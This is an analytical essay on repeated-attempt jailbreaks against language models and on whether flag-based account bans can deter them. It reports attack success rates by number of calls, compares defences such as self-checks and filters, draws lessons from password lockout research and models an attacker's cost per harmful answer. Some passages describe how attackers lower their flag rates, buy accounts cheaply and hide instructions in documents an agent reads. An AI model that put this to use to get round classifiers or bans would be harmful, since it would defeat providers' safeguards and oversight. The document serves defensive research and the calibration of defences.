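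The ranking of attacks changed with the number of calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, an adaptive tree search led random text changes by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but trailed by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. The previous section described a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini. A test with thousands of random variants may therefore be a poor guide for a provider with a strict limit, which needs to know which attacks do best in the first five or ten calls.

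Across five models, the most effective attack got answers to 98.7% of requests and needed 3.9 calls on average. A set of eight fixed templates reached 90.7%. These rates are probably too high because the judge was a safety classifier, and that type of judge overcounted successes in *Depth, Not Breadth*.

For the newer models, He and colleagues switched to a stricter judge and allowed 20 calls per request. Their own attack, which combines several known methods, succeeded on 85% of requests against GPT-5, 80% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It made an average of 7.2, 7.5 and 14.3 calls per request, respectively. Those averages include failed attacks, which each used all 20 calls. Successful attacks averaged about five calls on GPT-5, four on Gemini and seven or eight on Claude.

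If every failed call raises a flag and the provider locks an account at the fifth flag, the average successful attack on GPT-5 would avoid the lockout, because it succeeds on the fifth call, after four failures. The lockout would still stop slower attacks, and an attacker who had already raised four flags would be locked out at the first failed call on the next request.

The comparison leaves out multi-turn conversations and doesn't count the cost of tokens or the human effort of writing a good template. All the target models ran at temperature 0, so the attacks gained from varying the prompt and hardly at all from randomness in the answers.

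### Requests at the two extremes

Equal budgets make attacks comparable but reveal little about how they would perform with a larger budget. *Depth, Not Breadth* tried to extend its results from 100 tries to 1,000 with the Beta model behind SABER, but failed. The data came from an attack that sent each disguised request 100 times to models that first had to check the request themselves. The attack succeeded on 67% of requests to Llama, 22% to Qwen and 15% to Gemma. The fitted Beta model gave 55%, 19% and 9% for those 100 tries. For 1,000 tries, it predicted 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, all lower than the rates already reached in 100.

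The paper's explanation is that one Beta curve could not describe success rates with two peaks, since some requests succeeded on nearly every try while a long tail succeeded rarely. This explanation can't be complete, at least for Gemma. Only 22 of Gemma's 10,000 answers were successes, and they were spread over 15 requests, so no request can have succeeded more than eight times in 100.

The way the model was fitted may matter more. All three forecasts for 1,000 tries are just below the share that had already succeeded. This would happen if the fit treated every request that had not succeeded after 100 tries as one that never would. Yet many requests with a small chance of success per try also fail 100 times in a row, as the previous section showed. The failed forecasts are therefore weak evidence against SABER, which used a different fitting method and forecast its own data well. They are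 still a reason for caution in applying such forecasts to a model with extra defences, where the mix of easy, hard and impossible requests may be quite different.

Results are much more consistently all-or-nothing when a separate filter checks each request before the model sees it. In the same study, Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 checked 100 disguised requests, each sent 100 times unchanged. It let 10 through every time, blocked 86 every time, and gave mixed results on only 4, so resending the same text was almost useless against this filter.

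### Defences under repeated attempts

That result bears on whether a provider could stop resampling by making its refusals consistent instead of counting attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* compared Llama Guard with SAGE, a published self-check in which the model assesses the request and answers it in a single reply. The table shows how many of 100 requests got at least one harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B in 100 tries.

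| What the attacker sent | No defence | Self-check (SAGE) | Separate filter (Llama Guard 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same plain request each time | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random text changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| The same disguised request each time | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| A disguised request, reworded each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

With the self-check, only 4.7% of individual answers to the disguised requests were harmful, but repeated attempts broke 67 requests within 100 tries. The model samples its safety verdict along with its answer, so each try is another chance of a favourable verdict. The filter held up much better when the disguise stayed the same, but much worse when the wording varied, because each new wording could receive a new verdict.

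A defence's record on single answers can be a misleading guide to how well it withstands repeated attempts. Without a defence, about half of Gemma's individual answers to the disguised request were harmful, compared with 0.2% under the self-check and 4.4% under the filter. After 100 tries per request, the self-check had failed on 12 requests and the filter on 10, a difference too small to rank them. Another defence, SemanticSmooth, rewords each request several times and takes a vote. It cut the share of harmful answers on Llama from 50% to 33%, but the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 100 tries fell only from 95% to 93%.

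Less randomness helps in some cases. When the temperature dropped from 1 to 0, the number of requests that the repeated disguise broke under the self-check fell from 59 to 16 on Llama 3.1 8B, from 17 to 1 on Qwen and from 12 to 0 on Gemma. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B it fell only from 25 to 14. Without any defence, the drop on Llama 3.1 8B was from 96 to 83, since the likeliest answer to a well-disguised request may itself be harmful. (These numbers come from a separate run, which is why they differ slightly from the table.)

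An attacker can also restore the variation by changing the text. In tests by He and colleagues, random text changes succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, even though every target was kept at temperature 0. Low randomness therefore protects against little more than resending the same text.

A provider could instead store a refusal and return it whenever the same request comes back. None of these studies tests that directly. The filter's nearly fixed verdicts suggest stored refusals would stop exact repeats, but near-repeats are harder to recognise. *Depth, Not Breadth* tried a clean-up step meant to reduce random variants of a request to one standard form, but all 100 variants of each request were still different afterwards. To catch these, the store would have to match requests by meaning, and it might then refuse legitimate requests that resemble a harmful one.

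Training the model to refuse more reliably had the largest effect at high numbers of attempts. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used the random-changes attack from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* with up to 7,200 attempts per request. The paper's training method cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 14% on Llama 2 7B, and from 82% to 12% on the small Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 2B, some other training methods did equally well or slightly better.

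In the same data, the original Llama 2 had already answered 91.4% of the requests by the 1,200th attempt. Lowering the query limit from 7,200 attempts to 1,200 would therefore have reduced the success rate by less than 7 percentage points, compared with 84 for the training. To match the training, the limit would have to be far below 1,200. However, both models are small and old, and the attack was not adapted to the new training.

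### What changes when an account can be banned

None of these experiments measures a deployed limit. Franco leaves monitoring and other production safeguards out of the study. He and colleagues mention suspensions as a reason to count calls, but their tests never suspend the attacker. Their curves can still be used to forecast the effect of capping attempts at each harmful request. If a provider could enforce a cap of five, the success rate would be roughly the curve's value at five attempts, provided the attacker behaves as in the test.

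An account ban differs because its count carries over from one request to the next. In the test on GPT-5, He and colleagues' attack made about 719 calls for 100 requests; 85 calls succeeded and about 634 failed. If every failure had raised a flag and the provider had closed each account at the fifth flag, the attacker would have used about 127 accounts, or 1.5 per harmful answer. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack failed about 1,380 times and succeeded 46 times, so it would have used about 276 accounts, or six per harmful answer. The same ban might therefore barely inconvenience someone who wants one answer from GPT-5 but seriously hinder someone who wants a hundred from Claude.

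This estimate depends on how many failures raise a flag. The experiments don't measure that, but Franco's data allow a rough guess. The published rates imply that Fable 5 returned an empty reply to about 39% of the single persuasive rewordings, and Opus 4.8 to only about 2%. If each empty reply came from a classifier that also recorded a flag, and nothing else raised one, a limit of five flags would allow an average of about 13 such prompts on Fable 5 and more than 200 on Opus 4.8. An account using Opus 4.8 would last longer because that model mostly declined in ordinary text, which a provider has to detect another way.

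Attackers who expect a ban would also act differently from the programs in these tests. They could try their most promising wordings first, give up on a request after two or three failures, or avoid wordings that tend to trigger the classifier. They would then succeed more often per flag than the experiments suggest. However, a provider that reviews a flagged account can find the attempts that succeeded, and may act on them.

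These experiments also send only harmful requests, so they can estimate how many attacks a threshold of five flags would interrupt, but not how many virologists or security engineers would reach five flags in an ordinary week. *Depth, Not Breadth* likewise acknowledges that it did not measure how many legitimate requests the defences it compares would refuse.

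## What password security learned about limiting guesses

Websites have limited password guesses for decades, and researchers have studied which attacks those limits stop and which users they inconvenience. The limits easily protect a single account if its password is unpredictable. Most difficulties come from many people choosing the same passwords, and from attackers guessing at many accounts at once.

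### Online and offline guessing

In online guessing, an attacker submits passwords to a website's login page, so the site can count the failures and refuse further attempts. Offline guessing requires a stolen copy of the site's password file. A well-run site stores only a hash of each password, which is the result of a calculation that is easy to perform but impractical to reverse. The attacker computes the hash of each guess on their own machine and compares it with the stolen one. These guesses never reach the site, so it cannot limit them, just as the developer of an open-weight model cannot limit attempts on a downloaded copy. The site can only make each guess slower, by choosing in advance a hash that takes a lot of computation.

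Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014), in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, estimate that a password is probably safe from online guessing if it can withstand a million guesses (10^6), but that it must withstand about a hundred trillion (10^14) to be safe from offline guessing. *Pushing on String*, a follow-up article, gives the assumptions behind the larger number: four months of guessing at a million accounts, with 1,000 graphics processors that each make a billion guesses a second. Those assumptions give only about 10^13 guesses per account, a tenth of the stated estimate. The article calls both the online and offline estimates coarse, but even the lower offline figure is ten million times the online one.

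Much of the effort people put into stronger passwords is therefore wasted. A password that withstands a billion guesses is no safer than one that withstands a million, because both survive online guessing and both fall to offline guessing. Many passwords are too weak to survive offline guessing. *Pushing on String* cites a study of Carnegie Mellon University, where 48% of passwords would have fallen within 10^14 guesses despite the university's strict rules on how to compose them. Online guessing is much easier to restrict. According to the article, a site has few good reasons to allow hundreds of thousands of different guesses at one account, since an owner who has forgotten a password is unlikely to try more than a dozen or so.

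### Three strikes against a random PIN

How strong does a password need to be if the site limits guesses? In 2007, Florêncio, Herley and Coskun, in *Do Strong Web Passwords Accomplish Anything?*, answered this for a "three strikes" rule, under which three wrong guesses lock the account for 24 hours. Their example is a six-digit PIN. It has a million possible values, or about 20 bits of strength, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. An attacker who uses all three guesses every day for ten years makes

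3 × 365 × 10 = 10,950 guesses

and so covers about 1.1% of the million possibilities. Florêncio and colleagues regard even this as a very loose upper bound, because a site would notice thousands of failed logins on one account long before the ten years were over. They conclude that about 20 bits are enough against guessing at a single account, as long as a rule of this kind is in place. Anything stronger adds little, and no amount of strength helps when an attacker steals the password with a fake website or a program that records keystrokes.

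An attacker's chance of guessing a PIN grows in proportion to the number of guesses, because each wrong guess permanently rules out one PIN. Trying the same password twice is pointless, but a language model may answer a request it has just refused.

Florêncio and colleagues also describe a limit that starts gentler and becomes much stricter. The first failure causes a one-second delay, and the delay doubles with each further failure. An owner who mistypes a password twice barely notices. For an attacker, the delays from the first 25 failures add up to more than a year, which would allow 29 guesses in ten years instead of 10,950. This works only if nothing resets the count of failures, but at many sites the owner's next successful login resets it.

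### Why common passwords matter more than the number of possible ones

The 1.1% assumes that all PINs are equally likely. People who choose their own passwords often choose the same ones, and an attacker tries the most common ones first. If p₁ is the share of accounts that use the most common password, p₂ the share that use the second most common, and so on, then the chance that k guesses open a randomly chosen account is

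p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k

The number of possible passwords doesn't appear in this formula. Requiring longer passwords increases that number enormously, but adds little security if many users then choose the same long password.

*Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale* (Herley and Schechter, 2019) reports that studies of leaked passwords consistently find that a list of about 100 passwords covers roughly 5% of accounts. An attacker with 100 guesses at a random six-digit PIN succeeds 0.01% of the time, so a 100-guess limit is about 500 times less effective for passwords that people choose.

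Attackers who know something about the account's owner can do better still. *A Measurement Study of Authentication Rate-Limiting Mechanisms of Modern Websites* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments on leaked data in which the guessing program had personal details about each user and a password the user had chosen for another site. Within 100 guesses, it found the passwords of 73% of ordinary users and 32% of security-conscious ones. The US standards agency had written that limits on login attempts could readily deal with online guessing, but Lu and colleagues note that it removed the remark after these results came out.

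### One guess at each of many accounts

A per-account limit also misses an attacker who makes only a guess or two at each account. Florêncio and colleagues (2007) imagine a bank with ten million customers, all with six-digit PINs. Ten million guesses would open ten accounts on average, whether the attacker makes a million guesses at each of ten accounts or one guess at every account. The bank would easily notice the first approach, but the second leaves only one failure per account, which looks like a typing error.

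If customers choose their own passwords, the same attack opens far more accounts. When the 100 most common passwords cover 5% of accounts, the most common one covers at least 0.05%. Trying it once on each of ten million accounts would open at least 5,000 of them, and no account would have more than one strike.

Herley and Schechter call this breadth-first guessing, as opposed to depth-first guessing at a few chosen accounts. They point out that it makes most sense against services with very large numbers of users, which barely existed when the early advice on lockouts was written. They cite the network company Akamai, which counted 3.6 billion guessing attempts among the 8.3 billion logins it saw in November 2017.

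One remedy is to count failures by network address (IP address) as well as by account. This catches an attacker who sends every guess from a few machines, but many attackers have access to thousands or millions of addresses. A 2013 attack on the code-hosting site GitHub came from more than 40,000 addresses, as Tian, Herley and Schechter recount in *StopGuessing* (2018). Some of those addresses may belong to hijacked home computers, so blocking them can also block the computers' owners.

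Another remedy is to make accounts harder to find. Florêncio and colleagues suggest that a bank lengthen its customers' user names instead of their passwords. If only one in a hundred possible user names belongs to a real account, an attacker without a list of valid names wastes 99 guesses out of 100. Customers can write a user name on a note next to the screen, which they should not do with a password.

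Even a strong sign of an attack can mislead a site that ignores how much of its traffic is hostile. Herley and Schechter give the example of failed logins with one of the 100 most common passwords. These might make up 95% of attackers' requests but only 0.5% of everyone else's, so the sign is 190 times as frequent among attackers. If half of all requests come from attackers, more than 99% of such failures are attacks. If only 1% do, the proportion falls to about 66%, and a site that blocked every such failure would be wrong about a third of the time. The hostile share may change from day to day, so a fixed threshold that works well during an attack may block mostly honest users after it ends. Herley and Schechter's method therefore estimates the hostile share first. It identifies parts of the traffic with few or no attacks, uses them to estimate how honest users behave, and from this calculates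 the odds that any other request is an attack.

### The number of strikes

There is little evidence for the traditional limit of three failed attempts. Brostoff and Sasse studied the logins of 386 students at a university that had no lockouts. Over ten weeks the average student made 34.5 attempts, of which 3.3 failed. They recommended allowing ten failed attempts instead of three. Herley and Schechter summarise the result as showing that this change would have a negligible effect on security and prevent many needless lockouts. Some caution is warranted, however, because by the formula above, seven more guesses add p₄ + … + p₁₀ to an attacker's chance of success. That is negligible at a site with varied passwords but not at one where many people choose the same few.

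The current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are far more lenient. They allow up to 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account with the same authenticator, such as a password or a device that generates codes. The service must then disable that authenticator, and the owner has to set it up again. Agencies may choose a lower limit. NIST says the limit balances the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account. It gives the example of a six-digit one-time code, which 100 guesses would find about 0.01% of the time.

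Against common passwords, 100 guesses would succeed much more often. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the web version of the same rules, therefore also requires services to reject any new password that is on a list of common, expected or leaked ones. The list should cover the passwords an attacker would probably try before reaching the attempt limit. NIST considers a much longer list to be of little use, because the limit would already have stopped the attacker. The two measures depend on each other, because the list makes the first hundred guesses unproductive and the limit keeps the attacker from going far beyond them.

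The limit applies only to consecutive failed guesses, and NIST recommends that a successful login reset the count. If the owner logs in every day, an attacker could make up to 99 guesses a day, or about 36,000 a year, without reaching the limit. NIST permits further defences that might catch this, such as checks for unusual locations or timing patterns, but does not require them.

### What popular websites did

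Lu and colleagues, at Ohio State University, measured how popular websites limited guesses. They started from the 500 most visited sites in the United States in a December 2017 ranking and could test 182. Many of the others had no user accounts, required a phone number for each account or relied on another site's login. The researchers created their own accounts on each site they tested, and a program submitted wrong passwords until the site intervened or the number of failures passed 100. They varied the interval between guesses, up to 1,024 seconds (about 17 minutes), and tried changing the network address and deleting cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a browser.

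| What happened | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| The site allowed 100 failures, at most 8 seconds apart | 63 |
| It allowed them only with longer intervals, up to 17 minutes | 49 |
| It allowed them only if the program changed its network address | 19 |
| It stopped the program with a puzzle meant for humans | 23 |
| It locked the account, even for someone with the correct password | 28 |

Lu and colleagues class the 131 sites in the first three rows (72%), including Google, Facebook and Amazon, as susceptible to guessing. At the 63 sites in the first row, an attacker could make at least 10,800 guesses a day and reach a million in about three months. The 49 sites in the second row had a limit, but they removed old failures from the count so quickly that a slower program never reached it. Even the longest interval between guesses in the test allows 84 guesses a day at one account, enough to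 try the 100 most common passwords in less than two days.

The results may exaggerate the danger somewhat. A site with a limit of 150 failures would count as having no limit, because the test ended soon after 100. The researchers also left out a handful of sites that appeared to reject even the correct password after several failures. These may have had one of the better defences, since an attacker couldn't tell when a guess was right. The measurements are from 2018, so many of the sites have probably changed since. But a 2010 survey by Bonneau and Preibusch found much the same, with 126 of 150 sites still allowing a login after 100 failures.

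Tian and colleagues suggest two reasons, other than neglect, why large sites avoid three-strikes rules. An attacker can use the rules to lock people out, and a badly configured program that keeps submitting an old password can lock out its own user. Three proposals are meant to stop attackers with less harm to account owners. They either require proof that a human is present or give some failures more weight than others.

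### Human checks after failed logins

In *On Countering Online Dictionary Attacks with Login Histories and Humans-in-the-Loop* (2006), van Oorschot and Stubblebine looked for a defence for sites that cannot accept lockouts. They built on a 2002 proposal by Pinkas and Sander, which uses puzzles that people can solve but programs supposedly can't, such as reading distorted letters.

In the 2002 version, someone who enters the correct password on a familiar device is logged in immediately. On an unfamiliar device, they must solve a puzzle first. A wrong password also triggers a puzzle in a fixed fraction of cases, say 10%, and is rejected immediately in the rest. An attacker who sees a puzzle therefore can't tell whether the password was right. Whether a wrong password triggers a puzzle depends on the password itself, so trying the same one again gives the same result.

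The weakness is that each immediate rejection lets an attacker rule out a password without solving a puzzle. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely passwords. A program can try them all, ignore every puzzle, and rule out the 90,000 that are rejected immediately. The correct password is among the remaining 10,000, and the attacker will find it after solving about 5,000 puzzles on average.

Van Oorschot and Stubblebine add a count of each account's failed logins over a recent period, such as 30 days. Once the count reaches a threshold, every wrong password leads to a puzzle. With a threshold of five, an attacker can rule out only four or five passwords in each period without solving a puzzle, and needs to solve about 50,000 puzzles on average, ten times as many as without the count.

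The same counter makes logging in easier for travellers. If the owner has recently logged in from unfamiliar devices and the account has few failed logins, the correct password is enough without a puzzle. This also gives an attacker a few guesses without a puzzle at each such account, and those add up over a large site. Van Oorschot and Stubblebine accept the risk because they expect few accounts to be in this state at any time.

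Van Oorschot and Stubblebine calculated all of these gains rather than measuring them, and they compared their method with the 2002 proposal, not with plain strike counting. The calculations also assume that all passwords are equally likely. An attacker facing real passwords would try the most common ones first and have to solve far fewer puzzles. The puzzles are also no longer a reliable barrier. Lu and colleagues note that by 2018 several research groups had shown that software could solve many of them.

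### StopGuessing: heavier penalties for likely attacks

Tian and colleagues start from a simpler defence, which blocks a network address once it exceeds a set number of failed logins. But honest users can produce more failures than attackers. In the paper's simulation, an email program with an outdated password retries every five minutes and fails 288 times a day. A careful attacker makes only about 143 guesses a day from each address, so the simpler defence would block the email program first.

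StopGuessing, their replacement, gives each address a score instead of a count. It works as follows:

1. If the same wrong password arrives again for the same account, the system ignores it. Repeats are useless to an attacker but common among confused people and badly configured programs.
2. Every other failure adds a penalty, which is larger if the wrong password is one that often turns up in failed logins. Those are mostly the passwords attackers try.
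3. The penalty is smaller if the wrong password was a near miss. The system can't check this at once, because it doesn't keep readable passwords. It encrypts each failed attempt so that only the correct password unlocks it, and looks for typing errors when the owner finally logs in.
4. Successful logins from the same address earn some credit, and so does a cookie from an earlier login to the account. Without further failures, the score halves every 12 hours.
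5. The system blocks a login if the score exceeds a threshold, and the threshold is lower for accounts with commonly guessed passwords.

Tian and colleagues carry out the last step without storing a list of weak accounts, which would help an attacker who stole it. The system has to decide whether to block a login only when the submitted password is correct, since a wrong one fails anyway. The submitted password is then the account's own, so the system can look up how often attackers guess it and set the threshold accordingly. A blocked login gets the same error message as a wrong password, so the attacker doesn't learn that the guess was right.

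The StopGuessing paper tests its system on a simulated site with five million accounts, using passwords from a real leak with the 100 most common removed. It plots the number of accounts attackers opened against the number of honest users blocked by mistake, both for StopGuessing and for a simple count of failures per address. StopGuessing generally did better, but the size of the gain depends on where a site sets its threshold, and the paper gives no single figure for it.

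Most of the gain came from ignoring repeated guesses and lowering the threshold for accounts with weak passwords. The heavier penalty for commonly guessed passwords usually helped, but in some conditions it made the results worse. When an attacker and honest users share an address, the penalty counts against all of them, whereas a lower threshold affects only the few with weak passwords. *StopGuessing* therefore recommends, above all, protecting those accounts more aggressively.

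On its own, a ban on the 10,000 most common passwords made guessing about a hundred times less effective. With both the ban and the full system, attackers opened fewer than 20 of the five million accounts, and the system blocked fewer than 100 honest users.

Attackers could try to avoid the heavier penalties by dropping each password after 25 attempts, before the system recognises it as common. In the simulation, this cut the number of accounts they broke into by a factor of more than a thousand, because they had to give up their best guesses. The rates of typing errors, forgotten passwords and shared addresses are assumptions. Tian and colleagues stress that every site would need its own settings.

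### DALock: a second counter weighted by popularity

StopGuessing keeps a score for each network address, so an attacker with enough addresses can still spread guesses thinly across them. *DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2022) applies a similar idea to each account. It keeps the usual strike count and adds a "hit count", the total popularity of all the wrong passwords tried on the account. It locks the account when the hit count passes a threshold.

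Suppose the threshold is 0.5% (the numbers here are invented). If an attacker tries two passwords, each chosen by 0.3% of users, the hit count reaches 0.6% and the account locks. An owner who remembers a long phrase but not its exact spelling might try eight variants that almost nobody else has chosen. The hit count stays close to zero and the owner can keep trying, whereas a three-strikes rule would have locked the account after the third. In the earlier formula, a strike count limits only k, the number of terms in the sum, while the hit count limits something close to the sum itself.

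The system needs an estimate of how popular each password is. Blocki and Zhang consider two ways to get one, a standard password-strength meter and a compact table of approximate counts, with random noise added so that a stolen table would reveal little about any one person. Both make errors, so an attacker can look for passwords that are more popular than the system estimates. Finding the best set of such guesses is computationally hard, but a simple shortcut works well on real data, so Blocki and Zhang let their simulated attacker use it.

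In one simulation, the attacker's success rate was 0.05% with DALock and 1% with a three-strikes rule. Among accounts that nobody was attacking, DALock locked out 0.08% of users by mistake, while the three-strikes rule locked out 4%. Compared with a ten-strikes rule, DALock locked out a similar number of honest users but was substantially more secure.

Of the three proposals, this one shows the clearest gain over strike counting. It also helps against breadth-first guessing. If the same rates applied to ten million accounts, an attacker who targeted all of them would open about 5,000 instead of 100,000. But the users' mistakes were simulated, and Blocki and Zhang acknowledge that only a long study with real users could show how usable the system is. The hit count is also less useful against someone who knows the owner. A guess based on a pet's name or an old password may be rare in the population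 and barely raise the hit count, so the ordinary strike count has to stop it.

### Locking out the real owner

A lockout triggered by failed logins takes effect no matter who caused the failures, so anyone who knows a user name can lock the owner out by entering wrong passwords. Lu and colleagues found this weakness at 28 of the 51 sites that stopped their guessing program. Owners had to wait, reset the password or call customer service, and an attacker could lock the account again afterwards.

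The attack also works on a whole site at once. In 2007, Florêncio and colleagues gave the example of Fidelity, an investment company with about 30 million customers. If each account locked for 24 hours after three failures, someone with a complete list of user names could lock out every customer with 90 million login attempts. Repeating this every day would take about 1,040 attempts a second, which an attacker who controls many machines could easily manage. With a stricter limit, the attacker would need even fewer attempts. DALock is vulnerable too, since trying a couple of very common passwords may be enough to lock an account. Its low rate of needless lockouts applies only to accounts that are not under attack.

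Most remedies try to slow the attacker without locking the account. NIST suggests a test to detect automated programs before each attempt, or a wait that grows from 30 seconds to as much as an hour as the account nears its limit on failed attempts. Lu and colleagues found one site, the retailer Best Buy, that asked for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, after too many failed attempts. They prefer a second proof or a puzzle to even a short lockout.

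Florêncio and colleagues propose counting failed logins separately for network addresses from which the owner has logged in before. Failed logins from other addresses then lock out strangers but not the owner at home. *Pushing on String* recommends the same exemption, but adds that wrong guesses from a familiar address should still count, in case the attacker is using it too. The exemption doesn't help an owner who is travelling or has just bought a new phone. Their login attempts look much like the attacker's, and during an attack they may have to recover the account before they can use it.

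## A cost model for setting lockout thresholds

A website can calculate how many wrong passwords to allow. *Passlab* (Johnson, 2020) describes a tool that fits a curve to a leaked list of passwords and uses it to find the largest number of guesses that keeps an attacker's chance of success below a chosen level. With one such list, eight guesses at a random account succeed less than 2% of the time. The same target for a model with p = 0.1% would allow 20 attempts, but an AI provider can only enforce that limit per account, or per group of accounts it can link, and the attacker can open another account. In practice a lockout makes each harmful answer more expensive, so the provider needs to know how much more, and how many honest users it would lock out.

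### How far the comparison with passwords goes

Most terms from password guessing have a counterpart in repeated attempts on a refusal.

| Password guessing | Repeated attempts on a refusal |
|---|---|
| Guess | Attempt at a harmful request |
| Correct password | Harmful answer |
| Wrong password | Refused or blocked attempt |
| Count of failed logins | Count of flags |
| Lockout of the account under attack | Lockout of the attacker's own account |
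| New password | Patched model or classifier |

Flags differ from failed logins in two ways. First, a wrong password is certainly wrong, even if it's unclear who typed it, whereas a flag may be false. Second, passwords offer a way to clear honest mistakes. Blocki and Zhang assume that 7.5% of owners' login attempts fail, but a correct password resets the strike count because it suggests that the owner is back. An AI provider can't safely reset the count after a harmless request, since an attacker can send as many of those as they like. False flags therefore accumulate, and even a false-flag rate 150 times lower than that 7.5% can lock out many people.

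Each wrong guess also rules out a password, whereas a refusal doesn't make the next resampling attempt more likely to succeed. With 1,000 equally likely passwords, an attacker needs about 500 guesses on average and never more than 1,000. With p = 0.1%, an attacker resampling a model needs 1,000 attempts on average and has a 37% chance of still having failed after 1,000. In this respect the model is the harder target. But StopGuessing's rule of ignoring repeats generally doesn't work here, because the attack consists of resending the same harmful request.

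The biggest difference between password lockouts and AI lockouts is what they protect. A password guards one account, so once a website locks that account, the attacker can't get in by opening others. Any account can reach the same AI model, so an attacker who loses one can continue from another with the same chance of success. The price of a new account therefore largely determines how well an AI provider's ban works, though it hardly matters when a website locks the account under attack.

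Flags on an AI service normally count against the account that sent the request, so a stranger who knows only a user name can't lock the owner out the way they can on some websites. An attacker can still lock out an honest user by stealing their credentials, hiding instructions in a document that their agent reads, or triggering flags on a company account that both of them use.

A provider can also lower p for every account at once by patching the model or its classifiers, whereas a website can't strengthen its customers' passwords without asking them to choose new ones. But a customer can change a stolen password, while a provider can't take back a harmful answer.

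### What a harmful answer costs the attacker

Let c_q be the price of one query, c_a the price of a new account, and d the chance that a failed attempt raises a flag. The provider bans an account at its k-th flag, and the attacker then opens another. Suppose that successful attempts raise no flag and that p is constant.

One harmful answer takes 1/p attempts on average, of which (1 − p)/p fail. Those failures raise d × (1 − p)/p flags, and every k flags cost the attacker one account. The expected cost per harmful answer is therefore about

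c_q/p + [(1 − p)/p] × d × c_a/k

For small p, the factor 1 − p is close to 1, which leaves

(1/p) × (c_q + d × c_a/k)

Without bans, only c_q/p remains. *TRACE* (2026) uses this form, dividing the average effort per harmful request by the share of requests that succeed.

In an invented example, p = 0.1%, c_q = $0.01, c_a = $10, d = 90% and k = 5. The queries for one harmful answer cost $10. The failures raise about 900 flags, which use up 180 accounts at a cost of $1,800, so the total is about $1,810, or 181 times the cost without the ban.

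The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Lower value | Cost per answer | Higher value | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, p (0.1%) | 0.01% | $18,100 | 1% | $181 |
| Price of a query, c_q ($0.01) | $0.001 | $1,801 | $0.10 | $1,900 |
| Price of an account, c_a ($10) | $1 | $190 | $100 | $18,010 |
| Chance of a flag, d (90%) | 10% | $210 | 100% | $2,010 |
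| Strike threshold, k (5) | 3 | $3,010 | 10 | $910 |

The price of a query barely affects the attacker's cost, so a provider gains little by charging more per query. The cost depends almost entirely on the price of an account (c_a), the chance of a flag (d) and p, and the attacker has some influence over all three. An attacker who cuts d from 90% to 10% by finding a wording that classifiers seldom notice saves 88% of the cost. Buying accounts in bulk may also help. *Identity Amortization* (2026) shows that the cost per fake account falls when several accounts can share a phone number, so c_a is not really constant.

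An attacker who spends the expected cost of $1,810 has about a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer, and a 95% chance requires about $5,400. The formula underestimates the cost of the first answer to an easy request. With p = 50%, the full version gives $1.82, but the attacker has to buy a whole account for $10 first. The $1.82 figure is correct only as an average over many answers.

Averaging p over requests is misleading here as well. Suppose one request has p = 1% and another has p = 0.01%. Getting an answer costs $181 for the first and $18,100 for the second, an average of about $9,140. Calculating the cost from the average p, about 0.5%, gives only $358. A provider that publishes a single cost per harmful answer should therefore say which requests the figure covers.

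The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a success, but some wordings work for many requests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they define as one that succeeds on at least 75% of harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The cost was about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that an attacker using their method would need to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists.

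Those estimates multiply the price of an attempt by the number of candidate jailbreaks and the number of attempts on each, but leave out accounts and bans. In Timm and colleagues' method, the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. With the illustrative inputs, a candidate that fails all eight times would cost $14.40 in accounts, and four such candidates would double the $58. Bans may therefore add a lot to the cost of the search, but they add very little once the search is over. If p is 75%, the full formula gives $0.61 per harmful answer.

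### What the same rule costs honest users

Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags a fraction f of a user's legitimate requests, and that the flags are independent. In n requests the user collects n × f false flags on average. If this average is m, the chance of staying below k flags is close to

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

and the chance of a lockout is 1 minus that. (This is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.)

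A reasonable starting value for f is 0.05%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifier against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged that share of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the average false-flag rate was at most 0.05%. At that rate, a user who sends 2,000 requests would get one false flag on average. A three-strike limit would lock out about 8% of such users, and a five-strike limit about 0.4%.

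The result is very sensitive to f. An earlier version of the classifier flagged 0.38% of queries, or 7.6 per 2,000 requests. At that rate, a five-strike limit would lock out about 88% of users if all the flags were false. The improvement from 0.38% to 0.05% determines whether a five-strike rule is usable, though it may look minor to someone who only sees an occasional blocked answer.

An average rate also hides the higher false-flag rates of people who need the service for sensitive work. A security researcher who is falsely flagged on 2% of requests would get 40 flags in 2,000 requests, so any threshold below 10 would almost certainly lock them out. They would reach the fifth flag after about 250 requests on average. To keep their risk of lockout below 1%, the provider would have to allow about 55 flags, and at that threshold a harmful answer would cost the attacker only about $170.

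False flags are probably not independent either. If a user's software automatically resends each blocked request once, and the classifier blocks it again, the flags come in pairs. Three wrongly blocked requests then produce six flags, and the five-strike rule locks out 8% of users instead of 0.4%. If the classifier nearly always gives the same result for the same request, an exact repeat gives an attacker little extra chance of getting through, so a provider should count it only once.

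### Choosing the threshold

Together, the two calculations show what a provider gives up by raising the threshold. In this table, each user sends 2,000 requests, and the attacker's other inputs keep their illustrative values.

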